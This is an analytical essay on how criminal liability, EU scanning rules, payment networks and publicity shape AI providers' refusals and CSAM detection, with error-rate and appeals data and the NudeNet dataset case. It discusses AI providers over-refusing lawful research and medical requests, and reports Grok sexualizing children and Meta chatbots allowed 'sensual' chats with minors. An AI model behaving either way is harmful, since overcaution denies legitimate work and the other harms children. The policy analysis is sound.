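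Suppose that a provider loses $10 by refusing a lawful request, and that a new law raises L, its liability for fulfilling an illegal one, from $1,000 to $10,000. The provider used to refuse requests with more than about a 1 in 100 chance of being illegal. Now it refuses those with more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance. If one in 500 requests of some kind is illegal, the provider stops serving all of them, although its safeguards are no better at telling the illegal one from the other 499.

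A Minnesota law that took effect in August 2026 prohibits AI technology that adds realistic intimate body parts to a picture of a real person, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) objects that the law isn't narrow enough to target only apps built for undressing people. A company with a general image editor might respond by refusing medical illustrations as well. xAI sued to block the law as a violation of free speech. The judge refused to block it on September 4, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed.

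The objection is less persuasive as a defense of xAI's own conduct. The company could have tested its editor on photographs of consenting adults and learned that it would undress people, without generating any CSAM. Its American competitors faced the same legal risk in testing, and Pfefferkorn described xAI as a possible outlier among the larger platforms.

The objection is also weaker against a law that judges a provider by its safeguards, as the EU's new ban does, because a careful provider can reduce its liability without refusing every doubtful request. The provider may still have to show a court or regulator that its safeguards work, which is difficult if it can't legally test them.

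## Whether liability decides where the line falls

People who think CSAM law makes providers too cautious and people who think it is too lenient both assume that providers respond to liability. Defenders of a fixed line expect liability to matter less, since they think a responsible company would refuse to sexualize children whatever the law said.

These views predict different behavior. If liability decides what providers refuse, they should refuse more in media and countries where the law is harsher, and their refusals should change soon after the law does. If providers refuse because they believe the content is harmful, they should treat a story and a picture much alike, and new penalties should make little difference. If they care most about customers, the press and business partners, their rules should change after scandals even when the law stays the same.

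### Images and written fiction

US law is much harsher on images than on text, which can be obscene but can't be CSAM. Prosecutions over text are rare, and the usual maximum for a first offense is five years per count, compared with 20 for an obscene image of a child. But in 2021 a Texas jury convicted Thomas Arthur, who ran a paid website of stories about the sexual abuse of children, on charges covering both stories and drawings, and a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison.

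OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless prohibit sexual content about minors in both media, including fiction. Their written rules don't follow the difference in US penalties, which counts against the simplest version of the liability view.

Suppose a provider loses $1 by refusing a lawful request of this kind, and expects to lose $1 million by serving an illegal request for an image but only $10,000 by serving one for a story. Under the threshold formula, C / (C + L), it would refuse image requests that have more than about a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of being illegal, and story requests that have more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance. If one request in ten is illegal, it refuses both, even though its liability for images is 100 times higher. Both views therefore predict identical rules when refusing costs almost nothing. Telling them apart would require looking at requests that are costly to refuse,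 such as the researcher's request for help with grooming transcripts.

Foreign law also complicates the comparison. Canada's criminal code covers some written material about sex with minors, so a company with one rule for the whole world may be following a stricter country's law.

Meta's chatbots provide more direct evidence. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document that allowed the chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. According to the document, Meta's legal staff were among those who approved it. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Meta had permitted text that its rivals' rules would probably have prohibited, and it changed its rules on what to refuse because of a journalist's questions, with no change in the law.

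Providers also set fixed lines where they face much less criminal liability. OpenAI forbids its models to write detailed weapon-making instructions in any context, although Americans can usually publish such instructions legally unless they intend to help someone commit a crime.

### Providers under the same law

xAI operates under the same federal statutes as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and has a similar written rule, yet Grok sexualized children on a large scale. A law that applies equally to all four can't by itself explain why one of them had such weak safeguards.

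Liability can still influence all providers. A company that attracts customers by being less restrictive loses more when it refuses a request. If L is $1,000 and refusing a lawful request costs an ordinary provider $10, that provider will accept requests with up to about a 1 in 100 chance of being illegal. A company that would lose $100 will accept up to about 1 in 11. Raising L would make both more cautious, but their thresholds would still differ. Critics who want more liability would expect roughly this result.

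One of the changes to Grok followed the law closely. In January 2026 X said it would stop users everywhere from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing. It also said it would stop users from generating new images of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only in countries where that was illegal. The second restriction was mostly about adults, but it shows that a provider can vary what it refuses by country. OpenAI's published rule on minors does not vary by country.

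### The EU's first gap, in 2020

The EU has twice withdrawn legal permission for companies to scan private messages for CSAM, and twice restored it. Because the EU made these changes for its own reasons, researchers can use them as a natural experiment to study how companies respond to legal risk when they scan. Scanning is a different activity from refusing a request, however.

The EU's ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of communications. On December 21, 2020, it began to cover messaging apps and web-based email, according to the preamble reproduced in Europalov's *Kommunikasjonsverndirektivet* (2026), a Norwegian page on EU legislation. Companies that scanned these services without users' consent now risked breaking the law. Reports to NCMEC concerning the EU fell by about 58% before the EU passed a temporary exemption in 2021.

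Most of that probably came from one company, so the law's effect may be smaller than it looks. Facebook, which filed about 95% of the industry's reports to NCMEC in 2020, switched off scanning of private messages in the EU. Google and Microsoft were among the companies that said they would continue scanning, though the same directive applied to them.

### The second gap, in 2026

The EU extended the exemption once, until April 3, 2026. The European Parliament rejected a further extension in March, and the exemption lapsed. heise online's *Chat control* reports that a European Commission spokesperson said companies could no longer proactively look for abuse in private communications. But IWF's *EU Failure on Child Safety* says EU law did not explicitly prohibit detection but left companies unsure whether it was lawful.

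Child-protection groups expected the lapse to do serious damage. In *A new child safety gap in Europe and why it matters everywhere*, Thorn predicted that companies might have to limit detection connected with EU users even on systems outside Europe. Instead, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap announced on the day of the lapse that they would continue detection. Their joint statement, published in Google's *Reaffirming our commitment to child safety*, describes detection as "not just a matter of law, but of protecting children." The companies were lobbying for a new exemption at the time, so the statement is better evidence of their plans than of their motives.

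*Platforms face EU legal 'gray zone'* (Tar, 2026) reported that the four companies faced a greater chance of legal challenges. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil liberties group, had sued over Meta's scanning three years earlier, and the case was before a higher court in Munich in August, according to *Streit um Chatkontrolle* (Rath, 2026).

Germany has the best available figures on reports after the lapse. According to Meister (2026), in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, its federal police were still receiving more than 500 tips a day from NCMEC in June, though they had warned that tips would fall drastically. The number had dropped slightly, but the police said it often fluctuates and that they could not establish a specific link to the lapse.

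These figures don't rule out a modest effect. They include tips about public posts and stored files, which the exemption never covered. If a fifth of the tips came from private messages and a quarter of those stopped, the total would fall by only 5%, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Meta had also begun encrypting Messenger conversations by default in late 2023, so it had fewer messages to scan than in 2020. Still, the German numbers show nothing like the 58% fall of the first gap.

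Meta stopped scanning in 2020 but continued in 2026, perhaps because it had learned from the criticism it received the first time. The law had also changed by then. The Digital Services Act, a newer EU law on online platforms, requires companies to deal with illegal content they know about. IWF's *‘Irresponsible failure’* describes companies as caught between that duty and the privacy rules, and Meister reports that some relied on the act, or on their own terms of service, as a legal basis for scanning.

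The companies could also reasonably guess that few officials were eager to punish them, because four European commissioners had publicly criticized the Parliament for not extending the exemption. A company's expected loss may hardly change when an activity becomes legally doubtful but the authorities still want it to continue. The 2026 gap therefore shows that companies will accept some legal risk to keep scanning, but not what they would do if they expected a large fine.

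### After the exemption returned

On July 9, members of the European Parliament voted 314 to 276 in favor of rejecting the new exemption, but it survived because rejection required 361 votes (Breyer, *EU Parliament greenlights Chat Control 1.0*, 2026). The member states gave their final approval on July 23 (CADE, *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection*, 2026). The exemption took effect on July 31 and runs until April 3, 2028.

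It no longer covers end-to-end encrypted messages, such as those on WhatsApp and Signal (Euronews, *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028*, 2026). Breyer, a former member of the Parliament who campaigns against scanning, calls this change symbolic because providers don't scan those messages anyway.

The four companies had promised to keep scanning throughout the gap, so a jump in their reports after July is unlikely. Smaller companies might have stopped quietly and then resumed. By the end of January 2027, companies that use the exemption must publish how many cases they found, how often their tools were wrong, and what happened when users complained. Those figures will help, but researchers will also need monthly counts for each company from before, during and after the gap.

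Even perfect data on scanning would be little help in understanding refusals, because privacy law gives companies a reason not to scan people's messages, but no comparable law discourages them from refusing lawful requests. The EU gap was unusual because it made intervening legally riskier.

### Bad publicity, payment networks and app stores

Press coverage changed Meta's chatbot rules and helped change Amazon's reporting of training data. Publicity can also make a company less strict. In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to check photographs for known CSAM before users uploaded them to iCloud. US law neither required nor prohibited the plan, but Apple abandoned it the following year after privacy advocates and security researchers objected.

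Payment networks can change what a site carries faster than any legislature can. On December 4, 2020, the New York Times published a column about videos of child abuse on Pornhub. Within a week Visa and Mastercard had stopped processing payments on the site, and within two weeks Pornhub had taken down every video from unverified users, which was most of its library, without any action by Congress. But the card companies may have been worried about their own liability. A victim did sue Visa, and in 2022 a federal judge allowed part of her case to proceed.

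Civitai, a site where people share AI image models, is a smaller case of this kind. It lost its card processor in May 2025 because it allowed sexual content. That month it also banned models made to imitate real people, saying that potential payment partners required it. Congress had just passed the Take It Down Act, so it's unclear from the timing alone how much of the change was due to the law.

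Apple removed the blogging service Tumblr from its App Store in November 2018 after CSAM appeared on the site. Weeks later Tumblr announced a ban on nearly all adult content, most of it legal. A former engineer told Vox that Tumblr had already been working on the ban for months and that its owner only brought the date forward. By that account, Apple's decision may have hastened the ban but was not the original reason for it.

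### Attorneys general and employees

Attorneys general can turn a scandal into a legal threat. After the reports about Meta's chatbots, 44 of them warned AI companies in a joint letter that they would hold the companies accountable for harming children. The letter may have led the companies to expect larger losses, even though it created no new offense. Its effect is hard to measure because the press was also criticizing the companies at the time. The same problem arises with xAI, which tightened Grok's safeguards while facing pressure from attorneys general, foreign bans and very bad publicity.

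The effect of employees' beliefs is even harder to isolate. Platform workers told Grossman and colleagues that they scanned voluntarily, but those workers may care more than most. Expensive precautions that outsiders wouldn't notice are better evidence. For example, Google has people review newly found CSAM, even though federal law would protect the company if its reports were careless. Fear of CSAM penalties can't explain this review, though Google may do it partly to avoid losing innocent customers.

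### What the law does explain

The clearest effect of the law is on reporting. NCMEC credits the REPORT Act with part of the recent jump in enticement reports.

An older change in American law shows that liability can also make a company withdraw a lawful service. In March 2018 Congress passed FOSTA, which made it easier to prosecute and sue websites that facilitate prostitution or sex trafficking. Craigslist closed its personal ads within days, before the president signed the bill, saying it couldn't risk its other services. The ads were free, so closing them cost Craigslist little. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, later found that prosecutors had used the law's new criminal offense only once in about three years. Craigslist had reacted to the possibility of liability, and an AI provider may do the same when deciding what its model should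 refuse.

Liability probably has little effect on whether major providers refuse to write sexual content about children. They have other strong reasons to refuse, and they refuse even prose, which carries much lower US penalties. Liability could matter a great deal for requests that are lawful and useful but look suspicious, like the researcher's, because a small change in L can reverse the decision. Nobody has published evidence showing how often that happens.

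### How to find out

The EU's new ban on AI systems without adequate safeguards is a better test than the scanning rules, because it raises a provider's liability for what its model generates. INHOPE notes that the ban takes its definitions from a 2011 directive. Those definitions cover visual material and live performances, so the ban does not apply to prose. If liability drives refusals, providers should have become more cautious about images of children than about text.

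An auditor could check this using only lawful requests. Half might concern images, such as illustrating a pediatric textbook, and half might concern text, such as summarizing a court ruling on abuse. Suppose a provider refused 4% of each kind before the ban and now refuses 10% of the image requests and 5% of the text requests. Refusals would have risen by five percentage points more for images than for text, and that difference would be an estimate of the ban's effect. Sending the same requests from the EU and the United States would show whether the provider had changed its rules only in Europe.

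Providers had months to prepare for the ban, so the "before" measurements should come from well before December 2026. An auditor could still test the older models that remain available to developers, although the provider may have changed the filters around them. Companies sometimes publish how often a new model refuses harmless test prompts, but they choose the prompts themselves. Their logs would be much better, especially if they separated refusals by subject, medium and country, and recorded which ones a human reviewer later judged mistaken.

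Emails between a company's lawyers and the people who set its rules might reveal why the company changed those rules, which refusal rates alone would not. The lawsuits against xAI could make some such emails public.

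## How often matching and scanning flag innocent people

Outsiders can't count the lawful requests that AI models refuse, but they have some evidence about wrongful flags, because police forces record the reports they receive and an EU regulation requires some companies to publish error figures. Nearly all of this evidence comes from email, messaging, social media and cloud storage. AI providers now use the same kinds of tools on their users' uploads, so this evidence is the best available guide to how often they will flag innocent people.

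Published error rates range from 1 in 50 billion to almost one in two, mostly because they measure different things. A flag can be wrong in three ways:

- The system misidentifies a lawful file, such as a holiday photograph, as CSAM.
- The file really is CSAM, but the person who has it did nothing criminal.
- The file is illegal under the US law that the provider follows, but lawful where the user lives.

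### Two fathers' medical photographs

In February 2021 two fathers, one in San Francisco and one in Houston, photographed infections on their young children's genitals because medical staff had asked for pictures. Google's software flagged the photographs as CSAM. In 2022, after the New York Times had reported the cases, the US digital rights group EFF wrote that Google's employees had failed to catch the mistakes and that Google had reported both men without telling them.

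The pictures were new, so a classifier must have flagged them, not a hash list. They weren't CSAM, because under federal law a picture of a child's genitals qualifies only if it is a "lascivious exhibition," which a photograph taken for a doctor is not.

Police in both cities investigated and quickly cleared the fathers. The San Francisco father, whom the Times called Mark, then showed Google a police document stating that there had been "no crime committed." Google still refused to restore his account. He lost nearly a decade of emails, contacts and photographs, as well as his Google phone plan, according to The Daily Beast's *Google Brought Cops Down on Dad Who Took Medical Pics*.

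Google's staff had also looked through Mark's whole collection of photos of family and friends. Google still says that it may examine other content in an account after finding CSAM, partly to decide on a proportionate penalty. This didn't help Mark, but it can help an innocent user, since a few medical pictures look much less suspicious in an ordinary family album than on their own.

EFF guessed that Google might have wrongly accused hundreds or thousands of other people, but had no count to base this on. It also noted that Google had flagged the two men within a day of each other, which could be a coincidence or a sign that part of the system was malfunctioning at the time.

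### Cases from 2025 and 2026

In the summer of 2025 the BBC reported on three Instagram users whom Meta had permanently banned for breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. Meta restored all three accounts after the BBC asked its press office about them. More than 100 other people told the BBC that Meta had wrongly banned them too. Those people chose to come forward, and some may have broken the rules, so their number is a poor guide to Meta's error rate. The three restored accounts are better evidence that Meta's appeals process had failed to fix its mistakes.

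Google users made similar complaints in early 2026. PiunikaWeb, a technology news site, collected Reddit posts from people who said Google had disabled their accounts over family photographs. One was a freelancer who had backed up 6,000 pictures of his niece and nephews. He said he lost access to his freelancing sites, his banking service and his home security cameras, and that Google restored the account within 24 hours of his second appeal. Another user said Google had rejected an appeal in ten minutes. Nobody has verified these posts, and they don't show what Google's systems had found.

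The police can make the same kind of mistake. *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist* (Meister, 2026) describes a 2025 notice in which the BKA, Germany's federal criminal police, urged the web hosting company Flokinet to remove two allegedly criminal videos. Both were ordinary YouTube videos. One showed the composer Hans Zimmer producing music for a film, and the other was a song by a Spanish opera singer. The Flokinet page that linked to them had been offline for six months.

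Flokinet pointed this out within two hours. The BKA withdrew the notice three days later, after journalists asked about it. The agency explained that when it seizes large amounts of data from criminal platforms, it automatically collects the links posted there and asks hosting companies to delete the content, so apparently nobody had watched the videos.

### Innocent people with illegal files

Some people have real CSAM without having looked for it. *Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder* (2025), the German government's answer to questions from members of parliament, gives two examples. In one, a phone automatically saves an image that someone else posted in a group chat. In the other, parents find such an image on their child's phone and forward it to a teacher or other parents as a warning.

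A perfect scanner would flag all of these people. Since a reform in mid-2024, German prosecutors have again been able to drop such cases when the person's guilt is slight and there is no public interest in prosecuting. The government doesn't know how often they do, because its statistics don't separate dropped cases by offense. Police statistics don't show this either, because they count a case when the police hand it to prosecutors.

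EFF cites a Facebook study of 150 accounts that the company had reported to the authorities. Facebook judged that 75% of them had shared the images without malice, for example out of outrage or as a bad joke. This is evidence about users' motives, though EFF presents it as evidence that scanning is inaccurate. The images may all have been CSAM, and outrage is not a defense under US law, so many of these users are not legally innocent. Still, investigating them probably did little to protect children.

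The researcher with the grooming transcripts could have the same problem as the parents. A classifier can correctly identify grooming in her messages even though she is innocent, and a more accurate classifier would flag her more reliably. People who work with image datasets can have this problem too. Google suspended one developer's account over files in NudeNet, a research dataset.

### Figures from the police

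German police figures are the most widely quoted evidence that scanning flags innocent people. Germany's federal criminal police (BKA) received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024 and found 106,353 of them, or 52%, criminally relevant under German law (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025). Meister reports that the share was still slightly more than half in June 2026 and calls the rest false reports.

The figures don't fully support that claim, because the announcement doesn't explain what was wrong with the other 99,375 reports. Some were presumably about misidentified family pictures, and others about material that is illegal in the United States but not in Germany. For example, German law allows a 17-year-old to take an intimate photograph of a consenting 17-year-old partner for private use. US federal law makes no such exception, so an American company that finds the photograph has to report it. Donata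 Vogtschmidt, a member of the German parliament for the Left party, objects that mistaken reports expose the private lives of minors in particular.

The criminally relevant half can also include innocent people, since it probably includes the parents who forward an image as a warning. The share of wrongful flags could therefore be higher or lower than the share of reports that are not criminally relevant.

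Even relevant reports often don't lead to a separate case. The BKA passed cases to state authorities about 16,000 times in 2024, according to its president, quoted in heise online's *Sexual abuse*. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2023) gives three reasons why European police forces open far fewer cases than they receive reports: some reports contain too little information, several may concern one suspect, and some show exploitative material that isn't criminal under national law. Only the last reason suggests that the user may have done nothing illegal.

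Irish figures are older but more informative. The Irish police told the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, that NCMEC had sent them 4,192 reports in 2020. The police confirmed 852 of these as CSAM and classed 471 as false positives, leaving more than two-thirds in neither group. The error rate is 11% by the police's count of false positives, or 80% if every unconfirmed report is treated as a mistake.

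Campaigners also quote the Swiss federal police as saying that at least 80% of the reports they receive are not criminally relevant. The figure usually appears without a year or a number of reports, so it is hard to compare with the others.

The numbers in this table should not be ranked, because each police force counted something different.

| Country and year | Reports received | What the police counted | Share |
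| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Germany, 2023 | 180,287 | 89,336 criminally relevant under German law | 50% |
| Germany, 2024 | 205,728 | 106,353 criminally relevant under German law | 52% |
| Ireland, 2020 | 4,192 | 852 confirmed as CSAM | 20% |
| Denmark, 2024 | 10,918 | 2,097 cases opened | 19% |

The Danish figures come from the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), which collected data from EU member states. Much of this data is incomplete. Poland counted 9,293 reports in 2024, while NCMEC counted 79,174 that concerned Poland. Sweden told the Commission that some of the reports it receives don't describe crimes under Swedish law, but didn't say how many.

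Better German data may follow. In September 2026, members of parliament from the right-wing AfD asked the German government how many of the 106,353 relevant reports had led to investigations, searches, charges or convictions, and whether a person checks every hash match before anyone is prosecuted (Rupp, Jünger and colleagues, 2026, *Effiziente Strafverfolgung im digitalen Raum*). A count of searches that ended without charges would be particularly useful, because a search is one of the worst consequences a report can have for an innocent user.

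### Why rare material produces many wrong flags

A classifier can judge almost every lawful file correctly and still be wrong about most of the files it flags. Suppose a provider scans 1 billion files, 10,000 of them illegal. Its classifier catches 95% of the illegal files and wrongly flags 1 lawful file in 10,000. It would correctly flag 9,500 files and wrongly flag about 100,000, so only about 9% of the flagged files would be illegal.

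Let s be the share of files that are illegal, d the share of illegal files that the system detects, and e the share of lawful files that it flags by mistake. Then

share of flags that are correct = (s × d) / (s × d + (1 − s) × e)

When s is tiny, even a small e produces more wrong flags than correct ones.

Hash matching largely avoids this problem. If it wrongly flags one in every billion lawful files, that is about one file in the same example. But if the hash list covers only 9,000 of the 10,000 illegal files, matching misses the other 1,000, which may include pictures of children who are being abused now.

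A provider can also raise the classifier's threshold for flagging a file. Suppose this reduces wrong flags to 1 in 10 million lawful files, but the classifier then catches only 60% of illegal files.

| Method | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hash matching | 9,000 | 1 | 0.01% |
| Classifier | 9,500 | 100,000 | 91% |
| Classifier with a stricter threshold | 6,000 | 100 | 1.6% |

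These numbers are invented, but the real share of illegal files may be even lower. In 2023 Microsoft scanned 11.7 billion items worldwide and identified about 32,000 as CSAM, or about one in 370,000. LinkedIn scanned about 25 million images and videos from the EU that year and found two. To find those two, a classifier that wrongly flagged 1 lawful file in 10,000 would also have flagged about 2,500 lawful ones. Both companies probably missed some CSAM, so the true shares could be higher.

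The European Commission's 2025 review confuses two of these measures. It says that a Thorn classifier can reach 99% precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate." Precision is the share of flags that are correct, so at 99% precision one flag in 100 is wrong. The false-positive rate, e in the formula, is the share of lawful files that the system flags. In the example with 1 billion files, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce about 1 million wrong flags, and precision would be below 1%.

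If a classifier catches 95% of illegal files, both of the Commission's figures can be true only if roughly one file in ten is illegal. That could be the case in a test set, but not among ordinary people's photographs. A legislator who relied on the Commission's sentence could expect far fewer wrong flags than a real service would produce.

### What companies' error rates measure

Google responded to the criticism over the two fathers in October 2022, when Jasper wrote that its combination of software and human reviewers kept the false-positive rate "extremely low." She didn't give the rate, and Google could have called it low whether one suspension in 10,000 was wrong or one in 100. Google had suspended about 270,000 accounts over CSAM in the first half of that year, so the first rate would mean 27 innocent people were suspended and the second would mean 2,700.

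Google has since given the European Commission figures for its messaging services in the EU. In 2023 human reviewers rejected 18 of the 1,576 files that hash matching had flagged (1.1%), and in 2024 they rejected 10 of 1,834 (0.5%). These figures don't cover the classifier, the kind of tool that flagged the fathers' photographs. Neither the figures nor Jasper's post shows how many people Google wrongly reported after its reviewers approved the flag.

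Google's 0.5% is the share of flagged files that were flagged wrongly. It can't be compared directly with the Commission's figure for PhotoDNA, no more than one false positive in 50 billion, which is a share of all the files checked. Google didn't say how many files it scanned, but if it had scanned 10 billion to get its 10 wrong flags in 2024, its error rate per file would have been one in a billion.

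The PhotoDNA figure comes from testing, and errors in real use seem to be more common. Microsoft, which developed PhotoDNA, processed 12.3 billion items in 2022 and reversed 17 of its initial decisions. That is still a very low rate, about one in 700 million, but it is some 70 times the rate in the tests. The comparison is rough because Microsoft may not have noticed every mistake, and some of the 17 may have come from a lawful picture on the hash list or a reviewer's judgment rather than a faulty match.

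Meta measures errors by counting the decisions it reverses. In 2023 it acted on 3.6 million pieces of content involving EU users and restored about 11,600 after appeals, an "error ratio" of 0.32%. The Commission had already warned in its 2023 review that reversals aren't necessarily the same as false positives, since the figure leaves out mistakes that nobody appeals or that the company wrongly upholds.

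Users appealed about 254,500 of those 3.6 million decisions, and Meta reversed about 11,600 of them, or 4.6%. If the other decisions had been wrong equally often, Meta would have made about 164,000 mistakes. That is probably too high, because people who know they are innocent have more reason to appeal. If Meta decided the appeals correctly, the true number was probably between 11,600 and 164,000.

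According to the Commission, LinkedIn's staff reviewed 75 files as potential CSAM in the second half of 2021, and the company reported the 31 they confirmed. Only six of those 31 were already known. EFF misreported these figures when it wrote that LinkedIn had reported 75 accounts to the EU authorities over matches with known CSAM, and that only 31 cases were real. Human reviewers rejected the 44 wrong flags, so LinkedIn never reported them, and the figures don't measure how often hash matching fails.

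Flags for text are less reliable. Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, told the Commission that its moderators took no action on 20% of the cases its software flagged in 2023, and on 13% in 2024. Most of these cases concerned grooming. AI providers who want to detect grooming in chats have to use similar tools, since they can't use hash matching when every conversation is new.

The Commission concluded in 2025 that human reviewers "overwhelmingly" confirm what the software flags. It also admitted that the data were insufficient to decide whether scanning was proportionate, but said it saw no sign that scanning was disproportionate. Breyer, in *Chat control evaluation report*, criticizes that reasoning and describes the error rates as significant. The data support the Commission on hash matching, at least for files that belong on the list, but they support neither side on classifiers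 for new images because no company gave a separate figure for those.

### Human review

A person who looks at each flagged file can correct most of a classifier's wrong flags. In the earlier example, reviewers would have to check about 109,500 files, which at a minute each would take about 1,800 hours, or roughly one person's working year. If they mistook one lawful file in 100 for illegal material, the company would report about 1,000 lawful files alongside the 9,500 illegal ones. Lawful files would make up about 10% of the reports, compared with 91% of the files flagged before review.

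Reviewers are best at catching obvious errors, such as a flagged picture of a sand dune. They are much worse when the picture does show what the classifier detected but was taken for an innocent reason. Google's reviewers looked at the fathers' photographs and got both cases wrong. Jasper says Google trains its reviewers with the help of medical professionals, which could help with pictures like these, but Google hasn't published any results.

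A reviewer can't clear someone whose phone saved a real abuse image from a group chat just by looking at the file. The reviewer would need to know how the image got there, whether the user opened it and what else was in the chat. To find out, the company has to read more of the user's private messages. A German couple's lawful photograph is just as hard to judge for a reviewer trained in US law, and the company may have to report it anyway.

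The Commission's 2023 review describes staff auditing only samples of hash matches. This makes sense if nearly all matches are correct, but a lawful picture mistakenly added to a hash list could then cause everyone who has a copy to be flagged. LinkedIn and Microsoft told the Commission that they, like Google, check the quality of hashes, and Meta said it reviews images that suddenly produce many matches. Checking one such image could prevent thousands of wrong flags.

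NCMEC and the police also check reports, but only after the company has named the user. The BKA says NCMEC examines companies' reports before forwarding them. Even so, nearly half of those that reach the BKA aren't criminally relevant in Germany. According to the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, the Irish police kept data about people even after clearing them.

### Appeals

Users' appeals to Google have become somewhat more successful since the fathers' case. In 2022, 378 users of its messaging services in the EU appealed against suspensions over child sexual abuse, and Google restored none of their accounts. That October, Jasper promised to let users submit more evidence, including documents from the police or independent professionals, the kind of evidence Google had refused to accept from Mark.

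| Company and year | Appeals from the EU | Successful appeals | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google, 2022 | 378 | 0 | 0% |
| Google, 2023 | 297 | 10 | 3.4% |
| Google, 2024 | 216 | 19 | 8.8% |
| Meta, 2022 | 29,000 | 3,700 | 12.8% |
| Meta, 2023 | 254,500 | 11,600 | 4.6% |
| Meta, 2024 | 76,900 | 1,800 | 2.3% |

Google counts accounts, while Meta counts pieces of content. Appeals to Google may have succeeded more often because the new evidence helped users, but Google could also have suspended more innocent people in 2024 or received fewer hopeless appeals. The success rate of appeals to Meta fell over the same period, which could mean that Meta made fewer mistakes or became less willing to admit them. The Commission declined to draw conclusions from the figures because the companies hadn't explained why they restored accounts or content.

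A low success rate for appeals is hard to interpret because offenders can appeal too, and they have reason to claim innocence. If 95 of 100 people who appeal are guilty, a perfect process would restore five accounts, while a process that rejected everyone would still get 95 decisions right.

An independent expert could test this by judging a random sample of rejected appeals without knowing what the company had decided. The expert would need legal permission to view the material, which few people have. Companies could more easily publish the number of users they suspended or reported who, to their knowledge, were later cleared by the police. They could also restore those users' accounts automatically unless they had another reason for the suspension.

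Innocent users may not know what to say in an appeal if they aren't told which file was flagged. One person in PiunikaWeb's article complained that Google hadn't identified the file. Companies can't send suspected CSAM back to the user, but they could describe it or give the upload date. An innocent parent who was told the file was "a photograph you uploaded on February 12" would know what to explain, and an offender given the same notice would learn little about how the detection works.

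In the EU, users of social networks and other online platforms can also take a dispute to an independent body under the Digital Services Act, but its decisions don't bind the company. They can go to court too. Google and Yubo told the Commission that none of their users in the EU had gone to court over these suspensions in 2023 or 2024.

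## What the rules cost child-protection researchers

People who build tools against child sexual abuse can be hindered by the criminal law on possessing and creating CSAM, by platforms that close their accounts, or by AI models that decline to help. Only a legislature can change the criminal law, but a company can restore an account or relax a refusal rule at any time. There is a detailed record of one developer's suspension, and engineers have described what the criminal law stops them from testing, but the main studies of these obstacles don't measure how often models refuse such work.

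### Mark Russo and the NudeNet dataset

Mark Russo, an independent developer, was building an app that detects nude images without sending them off the user's device. To test it, he used NudeNet, a public dataset for training nudity detectors, and unzipped it into his Google Drive. On July 31, 2025, according to 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data*, he lost access to his Google account, including 14 years of Gmail and the services that ran his apps and handled their advertising. Google told him the account had content involving "a child being sexually abused or exploited."

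Russo appealed the same day, explaining that the images came from what he had believed was a reputable research dataset of adults. Google rejected that appeal and a second one. Russo also contacted NCMEC and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity that runs Canada's hotline for reporting online child sexual exploitation. The charity examined the dataset, found CSAM and sent a removal notice to Academic Torrents, the site that distributed the dataset. The site then took the dataset down.

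Google reinstated Russo's account only after 404 Media asked about it for a story published that December. A spokesperson said that Google had detected CSAM in the account but that its review "should have determined that the user's upload was non-malicious."

The software was right about the files. NudeNet contains more than 700,000 images gathered from social media, image hosts and adult websites, according to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*. Using image matching and manual review, the charity found nearly 680 images that it knew or suspected were abuse and exploitation material or other harmful images of minors. More than 120 of them showed identified or known victims. The 680 figure uses the charity's own categories, which are broader than the US definition of CSAM, so it's unclear how many of the images would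 be illegal in the United States. The charity didn't search for abuse images that were new to it, so there may be more.

Russo was therefore innocent but had illegal files, so a more accurate scanner would also have flagged him. Google made its mistake afterwards, when its reviewers assessed his explanation.

He could hardly have found the images by looking. If about 680 of 700,000 images are harmful, someone who opens 1,000 at random has about a 38% chance of seeing no harmful ones ((1 − 680/700,000)^1,000). Even someone who saw one might not recognize it, since many of the images showed teenagers who could pass for adults.

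Google's scan did some good because it led to the removal of NudeNet, which Academic Torrents had offered since June 2019. The charity found more than 250 academic works that had cited the dataset, used it, or used a classifier trained on it. In a sample of 50 of these works, 13 had used the dataset itself. As far as 404 Media knew, only Russo had reported it to an organization that then got it removed, and he did so because Google had flagged his upload. But Google could have blocked the files and left his email working while it checked where they came from.

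Reporting the dataset didn't get Russo his account back, and federal law offers little protection to a developer who makes a similar discovery. The defense for promptly destroying or reporting CSAM applies only to people who possessed fewer than three images. A developer who finds 120 on her hard drive has to hope that prosecutors choose not to charge her. She might reasonably decide to delete the dataset and tell nobody, and other researchers would keep downloading it.

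### Who can check a dataset

The Canadian Centre for Child Protection puts more of the blame on researchers. Lloyd Richardson, its director of technology, called the presence of known CSAM in such datasets "largely preventable." The Centre wants people who distribute or use training data to have qualified organizations verify the images, and wants university ethics boards to ask where a project's data comes from. A university can reasonably do this, but someone working alone may find it much harder, because the organizations that keep hash lists don't open them to the public.

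Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper from Carnegie Mellon University and Thorn, summarize who can do what, mainly from a US perspective:

| | General public | AI developers and providers | Reporting hotlines | Police |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legally access CSAM | No | No, with narrow exceptions | Yes | Yes |
| Use hash lists | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Train a model on CSAM | No | No, with narrow exceptions | Yes | Yes |
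| Generate CSAM | No | No | No | Yes |

Police have the legal authority to test whether a model generates CSAM, but they may lack the money or expertise to do so, as Kale and colleagues note. Hotlines such as NCMEC can hold real images and give other organizations limited, secure access to them, but can't test what a generative model will produce.

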